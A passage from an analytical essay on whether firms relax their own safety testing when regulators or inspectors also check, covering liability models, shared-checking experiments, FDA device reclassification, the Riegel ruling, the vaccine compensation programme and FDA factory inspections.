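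Defects are more likely to escape when a firm overestimates the regulator. A firm that expects the regulator's catch rate, q, to be 0.9 will set its own, p, at 0.08. If the regulator's true rate is 0.3, the defect escapes 64% of the time. A firm could easily make this mistake. A manufacturer in the 1980s that mistook 510(k) clearance for a full safety review would have been relying on about 20 hours of staff time, spent mostly on whether the device was equivalent to an existing one.

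### What the firm pays when the regulator catches a defect

The firm cuts back on testing because a defect that the regulator catches costs it nothing. If the firm also loses L in that case, because it has to redesign the rejected product while its rivals sell theirs, then it pays for everything its own testing misses, whoever finds it. It goes back to p = 0.8, and with q at 0.5 the defect escapes both checks only 10% of the time.

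In practice, a firm that is caught will usually lose between nothing and L. At q = 0.5, the break-even point is a loss of half of L. The firm then sets p at 0.6 and 20% of defects escape, the same share as without a regulator. A regulator that quietly sends back a list of corrections is therefore more likely to make a firm relax its own checks than one that rejects the product and publishes its reasons. The model leaves out that a firm with more to lose from being caught also has more reason to hide bad results.

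A compliance defence has the opposite effect. If approval removes half of what the firm would lose from an escaped defect, and rejection costs it nothing, the firm sets p at 0.2 and the defect escapes 40% of the time. If approval removes the whole loss, the firm in the model does no testing and the public depends on the regulator alone, though a real firm would still worry about its reputation. Manufacturers of high-risk American devices face both effects, because rejection is expensive and approval protects them in court. In the model, if q is 0.5, rejection costs the firm the full L, and the defence removes half of L after approval, the two effects cancel out and 20% of defects escape.

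These calculations multiply the firm's miss rate by the regulator's miss rate on the defects the firm missed. It is easy to use the regulator's miss rate on all defects by mistake. Suppose the firm finds 80% of defects, and the regulator repeats the easier part of the firm's tests. The regulator finds half of all defects, but the firm has already found those, so 20% still escape. If the firm sees the regulator's 50% success rate and cuts back to finding 40%, 50% escape.

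The same problem affects OpenAI's layers of defence. If two checks each miss one flaw in ten, but half of each check's misses are flaws of a kind that neither can detect, together they miss more than five in a hundred, instead of the one in a hundred they would miss if their misses were independent. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage. An accident that destroyed that part cut them all.

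### Minimum standards backed by liability

Economists who study how regulation combines with lawsuits have mostly reached more favourable conclusions. They usually treat the regulator as setting a minimum standard that firms must meet, whereas the regulator in the model above looks for the same defect the firm has already looked for.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) examines how safety standards and liability work together. Each party in the model knows how much harm it could do. The regulator knows only how that harm varies across all the parties, so it has to set a single standard that is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability adjusts to each party's own risk but is too weak, because victims don't always sue and some parties couldn't pay in full. When both apply, each party takes the level of care that the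 standard requires or the level that the threat of lawsuits would have produced alone, whichever is higher. In this model, the standard can't make anyone less careful, because it doesn't reduce the damages that a careless party expects to pay.

In his numerical example, each party could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without lawsuits, the best single standard would require each party to spend $86.12 on care. When lawsuits are also possible, the best standard depends on how strong the threat of being sued is.

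| Assets of each party | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Best standard alongside liability | Parties the standard affects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them |

In the top row, the regulator can set a low standard because liability makes the more dangerous parties do more than the minimum. In the bottom row, lawsuits are too weak to make anyone exceed the standard, so regulation alone works just as well as combining the two.

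Shavell assumes that meeting the standard doesn't protect a party from lawsuits, which he describes as the general legal principle. In the top row of his numbers, a party that could cause $100,000 of harm spends about $89 on care because it fears being sued. If meeting the $70 standard gave it a complete defence, it would spend only $70, and an accident would be between six and seven times as likely. A lenient standard can be good policy if parties that meet it can still be sued, but combining it with immunity is dangerous.

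Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, go further and find that a minimum standard can lead a firm to do more than the standard requires. They leave out bankruptcy and harms nobody sues over, and study a different weakness of liability, that a firm often can't tell how much care a court will require. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if its care falls below the court's standard. Extra care therefore makes an accident less likely and, if one happens, makes a court less likely to find the firm negligent. If the firm is very unsure what standard the court will apply, a little more care hardly changes its chance of being found negligent, so it takes too little care.

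Suppose a firm thinks a court might demand anything from 0 to 100 hours of testing, with every number equally likely. If it does 60 hours, it has a 40% chance of falling short, and each further hour reduces that chance by one percentage point. Then a regulator requires at least 50 hours. The firm now expects the court to demand between 50 and 100, so its 60 hours have an 80% chance of falling short, and each further hour reduces that chance by two points. The firm already met the new rule, but it now has a stronger reason to do more testing.

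Kolstad and colleagues conclude that the best minimum standard of care is usually below the ideal level, since the firm will exceed it. They also find that a minimum makes things worse where firms are already too cautious, as they may be when they know almost exactly what courts will require. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, later added a mild assumption that the argument needed.

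The result depends heavily on how the firm interprets the new rule. In the example, the firm takes 50 hours as proof that a court won't accept less. It could just as reasonably infer that experts consider 50 hours enough and expect a court to agree, in which case the rule might lead it to test less. Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume the first interpretation, and they defend it by saying that no court of the time treated compliance as a complete defence to negligence. *Riegel* has since come close to making compliance a complete defence for devices with premarket approval.

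Some economists think that a good regulator makes lawsuits unnecessary. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, consider a regulator that requires and enforces more testing than the fear of lawsuits would produce. The firm does exactly what the regulator requires, with or without liability. Lawsuits then add nothing to safety but raise prices, because the firm passes on their cost. By their estimate, exempting well-regulated activities from liability would benefit consumers by 4% of drug sales if liability makes up 5% of a drug's costs, and by 66% if it makes up half. The range is wide because they didn't know the true share.

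Their argument follows from their assumptions, and the bottom row of Shavell's table is consistent with it. But its main evidence, that drug companies seldom run more clinical tests than the FDA requires, has two possible explanations. The FDA may require more than any company would do voluntarily, or companies may treat its requirements as the point where they can safely stop. If the second explanation is right, a company without FDA requirements might have done some of the extra testing itself.

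The argument also applies only to activities that the regulator can specify and enforce. An agency can require a trial with 3,000 patients, but it would find it much harder to make the company's scientists follow up an odd result that nobody else has noticed. Philipson and Sun accept that liability may do more good after a product goes on sale, when a firm's behaviour is harder to monitor. They also mention that the threat of lawsuits might influence the FDA itself, which could become stricter or more relaxed without it.

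### Sagan's guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. First, an added component can bring down the whole system. A second engine protects an aircraft if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, an added guard might be working for the attackers. Second, people shirk when they know that others are doing the same job. Third, people who feel safer may take bigger risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

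Shirking is the reason closest to relaxation. In Sagan's numerical illustration, one guard stops 75% of attacks, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Two guards then stop 84% of attacks, three stop 83%, and five stop only 56%. Six guards stop none, because each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much this result depends on the choice to subtract. If each new guard instead makes the others 15% less effective than they were, five guards stop about 92% of attacks, and adding more lowers that share only slowly. If the reduction is 5%, the share rises to nearly 100%. Bunn also pointed out that guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, so a larger force can make each guard braver. No public data showed which version was right, and he suggested collecting some from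 the mock attacks that nuclear plants already stage.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's reasons in a computer simulation. The risk of infiltrators was enough to make extra guards backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made the damage from infiltrators worse, while overcompensation didn't cause a backfire by itself. Like Sagan's figures, these results show what could happen under certain assumptions, and Bunn's objection applies to them too.

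That objection also applies to the model of the firm and the regulator. If testing costs rose more steeply, for example, the firm would reduce its testing less when a regulator arrived. The model predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size, which has to be estimated from observation.

### Experiments on shared checking

Experiments on shared checking have studied individuals, whose checking takes attention rather than money and who don't have lawyers to tell them how thorough a regulator is. The results apply better to two test engineers than to a company and a government agency, but they do show whether people check less carefully when someone else is checking too.

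In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people supervise a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes while doing two other tasks. An automated system made 144 decisions, and participants could check each one by opening two readings. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner at the next desk was checking the same decisions and that only the pair's joint result would count.

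People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Having a partner reduced each person's effort by about a quarter, much less than in the model, where two equal checkers each cut back by almost half. Pairs covered 125 decisions on average, counting those checked by at least one partner, which was too close to 112 for the researchers to rule out chance. Pairs would have covered about 137 if both partners had worked independently and as hard as the people working alone. The system never made a mistake, so the experiment measured effort and not how many errors people would have caught.

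A later study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include failures. People who shared the job each found 25% fewer of them than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than one person. But participants who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals. This resembles the change that restored the firm's effort in the model, since in both cases a partner's success no longer hides one's own failure. Individual feedback is a much lighter penalty than losing L.

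People may put in less effort without deciding to. Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* describes another experiment led by Cymek, in which 44 volunteers inspected electronic components for faults such as bad welds. Some worked alone, and others inspected parts that a robot had already checked. According to the British Psychological Society, those who worked with the robot looked less attentively, even though they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. A manager who sincerely says that the company tests as hard as ever could be wrong in the same way.

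Hospitals have used shared checking for decades, and many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, especially a child. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 young patients. Nurses nearly always did the double-check when the rules required it, but they rarely did it independently. Most double-checks were "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer. Primed checks were no better than a single nurse's check at reducing errors or their severity, and a double-check took 6.4 minutes on average.

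Other studies also give double-checking weak support. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that nurses carried out required double-checks for about half to almost all doses, depending on the setting, and that there isn't enough evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. They warn that it can shift responsibility between the two nurses, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 mistakes in ordering or preparing medicines could still be corrected when the double-check took place, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and hadn't noticed the mistake.

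The hospital evidence is mostly about two people missing the same error. A second nurse who hears the first one's calculation is likely to repeat its mistake, however hard she tries, and a regulator who starts from a company's own analysis has a similar problem. Westbrook and colleagues did find a benefit in one situation, when nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to. Errors were then rarer and less serious, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study. Those nurses may have asked for a second opinion because something looked wrong or because they had time to do it properly, so requiring all nurses to double-check might not produce the same benefit.

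## What manufacturers did when approval changed their legal exposure

In the model of the firm and the regulator, a manufacturer tests less when approval protects it in court. American law has at times strengthened this protection and at times weakened it, usually for only some products, so economists can compare what different manufacturers did afterward. They have inferred this behavior from patents, applications to the FDA, prices and reported injuries, without observing decisions inside the companies.

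### Devices that moved to a lighter class

When the FDA decides that a type of device needs less oversight, it can move the type to a lower class. Rogers collected these moves from 1980 to 2015 and compared the device types that moved with similar types that didn't. (The figures here come from the version of December 2025, and earlier drafts give different ones.)

The method compares the change in injuries among device types that moved with the change among types that did not. If yearly injuries rose from one to three for a type that moved, and from one to five for types that did not, the estimated effect of the move is two fewer injuries a year. This works if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the move. Rogers tried three comparison groups: types with similar records beforehand, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA moved later. For example, when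 the FDA moved daily-wear contact lenses, extended-wear lenses stayed in Class III and served as a comparison.

The FDA, on its own initiative, moved twelve device types from Class III to Class II, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion devices. Their makers then needed only 510(k) clearance, which is lighter than premarket approval, and Rogers treats their legal protection as roughly unchanged. In 1996 and 1998 the FDA moved many simpler products, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I. These products no longer needed any review before sale, and their makers lost the compliance defence that clearance had often given them.

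The table gives Rogers's preferred estimates, which use the types with similar earlier records. A result is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

| Move | Reports per device type per year | Average before the move | Estimated change | Significance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| III to II | Hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97 | 5% level |
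| III to II | Life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.67 | Not significant |
| III to II | Deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | 10% level only |
| II to I | Hospitalisations | 0.14 | −1.77 | 5% level |
| II to I | Life-threatening events | 0.07 | −0.65 | 10% level only |
| II to I | Deaths | 0.21 | −0.43 | 10% level only |

Hospitalisations rose after moves from Class III to Class II in all twelve of Rogers's calculations, which pair three comparison groups with four statistical methods. Seven of the rises were significant at the 5% level. The combined count of severe adverse events also rose, but by an amount that could be chance. Rogers concludes that severe adverse events did not increase, which is consistent with the combined count but not with the hospitalisation results.

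The lighter review may have let worse devices through, or patients may have used more of these devices, since manufacturers submitted about three more new ones per type each year, from a base of about one. Dividing injuries by use would help show which explanation is right, but Rogers could match only three of the twelve types to insurance claims. In a rough accounting, Rogers includes about one extra death a year per device type, with a margin of error that includes zero, and still values the new inventions at more than the harm.

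The results for moves to Class I look better. Hospitalisations fell by 1.77 a year per device type relative to the comparison group, where reports rose steeply after manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database in 1996. The fall can exceed the 0.14 a year that a device type averaged because it is measured against that rise. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61% to 71% lower than they would have been without the move, but accepts that the change in the database probably exaggerates the early part of the drop.

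Other records also suggest that safety improved. Serious-event reports from people other than manufacturers fell. Recalls dropped below those of the comparison devices about seven years after the moves, and were eventually lower by about half. For the 15 device types where Rogers could calculate injuries per medical procedure, the improvement was somewhat larger. The chance that a device type had at least one patent mentioning safety in a given year roughly doubled, from a little under 5%.

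### Whether lawsuits explain the improvement

Rogers attributes the improvement to lawsuits. A company that would now have to pay for injuries had more reason to prevent them. Larger companies, which have more to lose in court, did improve more. The chance that they filed a safety-related patent rose by more than 150%, and their serious events fell further than those of smaller companies, which can escape the largest judgments through bankruptcy. (Even the smaller companies in this comparison had shares on the stock market, because Rogers had no figures for the assets of private firms.)

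Rogers also looked at a later round in 2015, when the FDA moved more than 200 other device types from Class II to Class I. Most of these had already lost their legal protection, so the change removed the review but left the threat of lawsuits about the same. Rogers detected no change in serious events or recalls.

The 2015 round is the closest these studies come to testing relaxation by itself. If manufacturers had been skipping tests because they expected the FDA to catch their mistakes, they should have started testing more once the FDA stopped reviewing their products. Perhaps they did, and the extra testing made up for the lost review, but that would be a coincidence. More likely, clearance had caught few defects and manufacturers had never relied on it to catch them.

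The model from the previous section can reproduce both rounds. Suppose clearance catches 5% of the defects that a manufacturer misses, and the compliance defence halves what an escaped defect would cost the manufacturer. The manufacturer then finds 38% of defects, and 59% escape. Removing the defence alone cuts escapes to 23%, and removing the review as well cuts them to 20%, a further drop that would be hard to see in injury reports. With these numbers, almost all the added harm comes from giving legal protection in return for a review that finds very little.

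However, the dates don't fit this explanation perfectly. The *Lohr* ruling took most of the protection away from cleared devices in 1996, so device types that the FDA moved in 1998 had already lost it, as had types that stayed in Class II. One of Rogers's comparison groups consists entirely of types that stayed in Class II until 2019. Serious events also fell relative to that group, though the estimates are less certain, and a difference in legal exposure can't easily explain that decline.

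Rogers may also have looked too soon after 2015. After the moves of the 1990s, the larger fall in serious events took five to seven years to appear. Rogers's injury data end in 2019, so they cover only four years after the 2015 moves, and the recall data cover about eight.

Another difficulty is that the FDA picked these device types because they looked safe. To make the 1998 list, a type needed a well-understood way of working and no reported deaths in earlier years. Rogers compared the chosen types with others that had similar injury counts but weren't chosen. Some of those may have been riskier products that happened to have unusually few injuries for a few years. Their injuries would then have risen back to their usual level, and the chosen types would have looked better by comparison even if nothing about them had changed.

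Even if the whole effect is real, it applies to simple products with good records. None of the device types that moved to Class I sustains life. Rogers also finds that older types fared better after a move. On average, the share of reports that were serious fell only for types more than about 30 years old when they left Class III, or about 63 when they left Class II. The 30-year estimate is based on only 25 device types.

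### Approved devices after *Riegel*

The 2008 *Riegel* ruling confirmed that premarket approval blocks most injury claims. In one respect it is a cleaner experiment than a change in a device's class, because it reduced manufacturers' legal exposure without changing the FDA's review.

Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, compared high-risk and low-risk product categories before and after the ruling. Approvals rose in the high-risk categories relative to the low-risk ones, which suggests that manufacturers responded to the new protection.

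But a rise in approvals can be good or bad for patients. Fear of lawsuits may have kept useful devices off the market until the ruling. Manufacturers may also have become willing to sell devices they had doubts about. Each device still had to pass the FDA's review, so the effect on patients depends on how many of those doubts the FDA would have shared.

Gentry and McMichael also found that doctors changed how they treated patients with devices, and interpreted this as a sign that liability had shifted from manufacturers to doctors. A patient who can't sue the manufacturer may sue the doctor instead. Doctors can choose a different device or decline to implant one, but they can't redesign a device, and they know much less than its manufacturer about how it might fail. Part of the incentive to prevent harm may therefore have moved to people less able to prevent it.

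Galasso and Luo (*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, 2024) studied lawsuits that patients had already filed. They followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020, using federal records of large groups of related cases. During such litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, the company being sued was about 40% less likely to submit an FDA application for a new product in the same category. Competitors also became less likely to apply in that category, though the drop was smaller. Applications for other kinds of device were not affected, and applications in the category recovered soon after the cases ended.

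The devices that companies introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones. Galasso and Luo checked this by looking at how often injury reports involved death or injury and by searching patents for work on safety. The obvious explanation is that being sued made the companies more careful, though some improvement might have come anyway, because patients tend to sue over unusually bad devices and the next ones are likely to be better.

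Lawsuits can also delay repairs to a product's design. A company that redesigns a product during a lawsuit may give the plaintiff evidence that the original was defective, and Galasso and Luo report that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before doing so. Some of the 40% drop may reflect safer versions that were delayed for years.

Galasso and Luo found that litigation against devices with premarket approval fell after the 2008 *Riegel* decision. If lawsuits make later devices safer and *Riegel* caused this decline, approved devices may have become less safe than they would have been without the decision. This inference combines two separate results, and economists don't seem to have tested it directly by comparing injuries per approved device before and after *Riegel*.

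### The vaccine programme

Vaccine makers gained legal protection twenty years before *Riegel*. Between 1980 and 1986, people suing over vaccine injuries sought a total of $3.6 billion. Congress worried that manufacturers would stop making vaccines, so it set up the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began in October 1988. Anyone who believes a vaccine has injured them must first claim from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. Claimants who reject the decision can still sue the manufacturer, but not on several of the usual grounds, such as failure to warn.

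*The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009) compares the prices of two childhood vaccines, DTP and DT, to show what lawsuits had cost. The vaccines were almost the same, except that DTP also protected against whooping cough. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT cost 74. Then parents began to sue over brain injuries that they blamed on the whooping-cough component. By 1986 liability made up nearly 96% of the price of DTP.

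After the programme began, the price of DTP fell by 34%, adjusted for inflation and excluding the tax. The price of DT, which had attracted few lawsuits, rose slightly. Prices of other heavily litigated vaccines also fell, with drops ranging from 22% for mumps to 31% for measles. This is good evidence that the programme lowered prices.

The evidence on safety is much weaker. The national system for reporting vaccine injuries began only in 1990, so Philipson and colleagues couldn't compare injuries before and after the programme and instead compared older vaccines with newer ones. Five vaccines from before the programme averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses, and eight later ones averaged 9.3. The difference could have been due to chance, and they concluded that the newer vaccines were no less safe.

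Philipson and colleagues' own figures give a reason to distrust this measure. In the 1990s a new vaccine, DTaP, replaced DTP. They describe DTaP as the safer version, yet their data show 8.4 reports per 100,000 for DTaP and 4.4 for DTP. This is probably because they didn't know how many doses children had received, so they divided the reports by the number of children of the right age. For DTP, they kept counting children until 2006, long after DTaP had begun to replace it. A method that makes the safer vaccine look nearly twice as dangerous could easily miss a modest decline in safety across the industry.

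Philipson and colleagues also argue that vaccines already on sale in 1988 kept the same design, so the programme can't have made that design less safe. This is reasonable, although they acknowledge that the programme might have affected how carefully manufacturers made the vaccines.

The programme compensated injured people, whereas *Riegel* closed the courts to many patients without giving them a fund to claim from. By 2009 the programme had paid about $2.4 billion, and the average successful claimant received roughly $1 million, compared with about $420,000 in the early 1980s. But a fund doesn't replace the incentive that lawsuits provide, because every maker of a given vaccine pays the same tax per dose, however careful it is.

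### Michigan's immunity for drug makers

Drug makers generally have less protection than makers of approved devices. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that FDA approval of a drug's label doesn't block injury claims under state law.

A 1995 Michigan law gave drug makers and sellers immunity if the FDA had approved the drug and hadn't withdrawn it, the company hadn't obtained the approval by fraud, and the drug and its label complied with the approval. *Michigan Drug Immunity Repeal Gives Shot in the Arm to Plaintiffs’ Bar* (2023), a note by the law firm Secrest Wardle, lists these conditions. By 2023 no other state had a law like Michigan's.

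According to the Michigan Legislature (2023), supporters had said that lawsuits took money away from research, held back newer and safer drugs and raised insurance premiums. Opponents replied that the state already capped some damages and that product liability cases were declining. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, published a defence of the law, *State-Level Protection for Good-Faith Pharmaceutical Manufacturers* (2006), which argued that the FDA, not judges and juries, should decide whether a drug is safe.

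Michigan ended the immunity on February 13, 2024. Witnesses had told a state senate committee that it kept Michigan residents out of national cases over harmful drugs, and the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate S.B. 410* records the complaint that the law relied too much on the FDA. Faegre Drinker's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision* (2024) explains that courts still presume a company isn't liable unless the patient shows otherwise, and that caps on some damages remain. Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Pharma Shield Law Furthers Debate on FDA Preemption* reports industry groups' complaint that nobody knows what a patient must prove to overcome the presumption.

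Economists don't seem to have measured how Michigan's immunity for drug makers, which lasted almost thirty years, affected drug safety. They would have trouble doing so, because a company sells the same pill in Michigan as in Ohio, and only about 3% of Americans live in Michigan. The immunity removed a small part of the damages a company could expect to pay, so it gave the company almost no reason to run a smaller trial or ignore a warning sign. Patients in Michigan lost their claims but still benefited from whatever care the threat of lawsuits in the other 49 states produced. If the whole country had adopted Michigan's law, drug makers would have had much more reason to change their behaviour.

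### How demanding the regulator was

These results seem to conflict. Losing legal protection apparently made simple devices safer, while gaining it apparently did vaccines no harm.

| Change | Review before sale | Legal exposure | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class II to I, 1996 and 1998 | Ended | Rose, according to Rogers | Fewer serious events |
| Class II to I, 2015 | Ended | About the same | No detectable change |
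| Class III to II | Became lighter | About the same | More reported hospitalisations, perhaps from wider use |
| *Riegel*, 2008 | Unchanged | Fell | More approvals in high-risk categories |
| Vaccine programme, 1988 | Unchanged | Fell | Lower prices and no measurable harm |

Philipson and colleagues offer a way to reconcile them. They build on Philipson and Sun's case of a regulator that demands more safety than the fear of lawsuits would produce, a standard they call binding. Suppose a manufacturer that worried only about lawsuits would do 60 hours of testing. If the regulator requires 80, immunity changes only the price. If the regulator requires 30, the manufacturer does 60 while patients can sue, and may drop to 30 once they can't.

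On this account, the FDA's standard for vaccines was binding, so makers had to run large trials and keep to the approved product whether or not they faced lawsuits. Clearance for hospital beds and ventilator tubing was not binding because it checked only for equivalence, so lawsuits could push manufacturers well beyond what it required. The possible rise in hospitalisations after devices moved out of Class III also fits, since lowering a binding standard should reduce safety. Galasso and Luo's finding fits too, if the companies in their study could exceed the FDA's requirements.

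The weakness of this explanation is that nobody measured how binding the standards were. It becomes circular if we infer that a standard was binding from the fact that immunity did no harm, since that is the fact it is meant to explain. There is some independent evidence, such as how much longer FDA staff spent on a premarket approval than on a clearance, but hours of review are only a rough guide to how much safety a regulator gets.

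A standard can also bind in some respects and not in others, since the FDA can dictate the size of a trial more easily than how a manufacturer follows up an odd result. Philipson and colleagues accept that where liability makes up for gaps in FDA enforcement, removing it could lower safety as well as prices.

### From reported injuries to safety effort

These studies are strong evidence that manufacturers consider their legal exposure. It is unclear whether they test less when approval protects them, because none of the studies measured testing.

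Injuries depend on the manufacturer's effort, how many people use the product, how well doctors handle it and which companies sell it. After device types moved to Class I in the 1990s, the number of companies patenting in a device type for the first time rose by 72%. Newcomers with better designs could have reduced injuries even if the older companies tested as before. Rogers answers that even more newcomers arrived after 2015 and safety didn't improve, which is a fair reply if the follow-up was long enough.

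Safety patents are the closest these studies come to a record of effort. Only about 2% of the device patents contain any of the words Rogers searched for, such as "hazard" or "injury". One of them describes an alarm that warns of excess pressure in a medical gas gauge. Counting such patents can show that engineers were inventing safety features, but not whether a company ran another month of tests or delayed a launch because a result looked odd. If manufacturers became less careful, the change would mostly affect decisions like these.

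Another problem with reported injuries is that manufacturers file many of the reports, and a company that can be sued has a reason to file fewer. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA collected reports on about 100 product categories in a separate system that it never opened to the public. Galasso and Luo used this system to show that public access to injury reports substantially affects the likelihood of litigation. Some of the fall in reported injuries after a company loses its legal protection could therefore come from the company filing fewer reports.

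Rogers notes that the law requires manufacturers to report serious events, with criminal penalties for hiding them, and cites the 2015 round as evidence that lighter regulation doesn't reduce reporting. But legal exposure didn't change in 2015, so manufacturers had no new reason to hide events. The fall in reports from people other than manufacturers is better evidence, because patients and hospitals don't share the manufacturer's motive. The later fall in recalls is also better evidence, because the FDA supervises recalls and a company would find them difficult to hide.

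## What manufacturers did when inspection and review became stricter or looser

Changes in inspection or review affect the chance that someone notices poor work before a patient is hurt, whereas changes in injury law affect what the manufacturer loses afterward. Stricter or looser checks also usually give the manufacturer no new protection in court. Most of the evidence suggests that companies spend more on safety when checks become stricter, contrary to the idea that they relax when they expect an outside check. Inspections that the company can anticipate are a likely exception.

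### The 1962 drug law

Before 1962, an American drug company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. The company could start selling if the agency raised no objection within a set time, usually 60 days. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In October 1962 Congress passed a law that required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies and made companies wait for the FDA's explicit approval. The law also let the agency regulate clinical research, according to an essay on the FDA's history in the magazine Asterisk.

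To meet these demands, companies built departments to run trials, collect safety data and deal with FDA reviewers, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter describes in *Reputation and Power*. He told the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive that FDA officials had established the three-phase system of trials. He also pointed out that much of the agency's influence goes unreported. A company that expects a refusal may abandon a promising drug after the second phase, so the FDA never has to reject it.

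This is the opposite of what happens in the model of the firm and the regulator. The results differ because the FDA reviewed companies' own trials, so a company that left testing to the agency would have had nothing to submit.

Some evidence suggests that drug companies did little to ensure their products were effective when nobody required it. After 1962 the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective.

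Carpenter's history is good evidence of why managers acted as they did. According to the Harvard Gazette (2010), he examined the records of drug companies, medical associations, research hospitals and the FDA. But the law applied to every company, so he had no unregulated companies to compare them with. Controlled trials were already spreading through medicine, thalidomide had frightened the public, and American courts were making it easier to sue over defective products. By Carpenter's account, FDA officials had also begun to consider effectiveness in the 1950s, before the law required it. Some of the new departments would probably have appeared without the law, though nobody knows how many.

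The history also provides more evidence about required tests than about voluntary ones. A company can build a large trials department and still do only the tests the FDA requires, which is roughly what Philipson and Sun observed.

### Repeat visits by the same inspector

The 1962 law also required the FDA to inspect drug factories at least every two years. Unlike trial review, factory inspection has the problem that most of what affects quality happens when nobody from the agency is there, because an inspector spends a few days in a plant that runs all year.

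The FDA gives each inspection one of three grades. The best means the inspector found few or no faults, and the middle one leaves the company to correct its faults voluntarily. The worst, "official action indicated", means the faults are serious enough for the agency to act.

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, compared seven years of inspection results at medical device plants with the plants' later recalls. The paper's appendix counts 4,767 inspections, including 1,570 by an inspector who had already been to that plant. Bad results predicted more recalls, so inspectors were noticing real problems. But the results became an unreliable guide to future recalls as the same inspector kept returning.

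Recalls also became more frequent as the same inspector returned to a plant, regardless of what the inspector had found. Compared with the rate after the first visit, the recall rate was 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third. If a plant had a 10% chance of a recall in the period after the first visit, its chance would be about 12% after the second and 15% after the third.

Siemsen suggested that familiarity with an inspector was "enabling the plant to relax its standards", according to Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*. Ball emphasised complacency among inspectors when he spoke to Outsourcing-Pharma for *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). If both are right, this is mutual reliance between a factory and its inspector. But a complacent inspector could produce the same pattern even if the plant worked as hard as before,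 because a fault that the inspector overlooks stays in place until it causes a recall.

The 57% figure is also less certain than the 21%. The sample includes 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits, and the FDA may send an inspector back because the plant has problems. Ball and colleagues recommend rotating inspectors. This would help whichever side had been relaxing, so a later fall in recalls wouldn't show which side it was.

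### Announced and unannounced visits

Suppose a plant spends $1 million a year keeping its equipment and records in order. It could instead neglect them and spend $100,000 tidying up before an inspection. If the inspector gives eight weeks' notice, tidying up is much cheaper, and the plant still passes and avoids the $5 million a bad finding would cost.

A plant that has let its standards slip loses $5 million if an inspector arrives without notice. Maintaining standards is then worth the money only if the chance of a visit in any year is above 20%, or above 40% if inspectors miss half of the problems. Surprise visits therefore give plants a financial reason to maintain standards only if the visits are fairly likely and the findings are expensive.

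The FDA has long given foreign factories advance notice of inspections. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that inspections in the United States were almost always unannounced, while foreign plants got up to 12 weeks' notice. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) lists practical reasons for the notice, including visas, translators and the cost of sending someone abroad only to find the right staff absent. The GAO warned that manufacturers may have used the time to fix problems before the inspectors arrived.

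Inspectors want plants to fix problems, but a repair may not last, and a plant may hide a fault instead of repairing it. David Ridley, a health economist at Duke University, says in Duke Fuqua's *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections* that some "bad-actor firms" have used notice of an inspection to hide problems.

The FDA first tried surprise visits in India on a large scale in 2014. According to Newsweek (2019), the agency's staff arranged travel through the US embassy because people in the FDA's own India office had been leaking inspection plans to companies. The first visit was to a factory owned by Ranbaxy, a drug maker that had pleaded guilty to federal drug safety charges the year before. Inspectors found that staff had retested failed materials until they passed, and the FDA banned the factory's products from the United States later that month. Surprise visits can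 uncover such problems, but the agency already had strong reason to expect trouble at this factory, so the case is not evidence of how an ordinary factory behaves when it gets notice.

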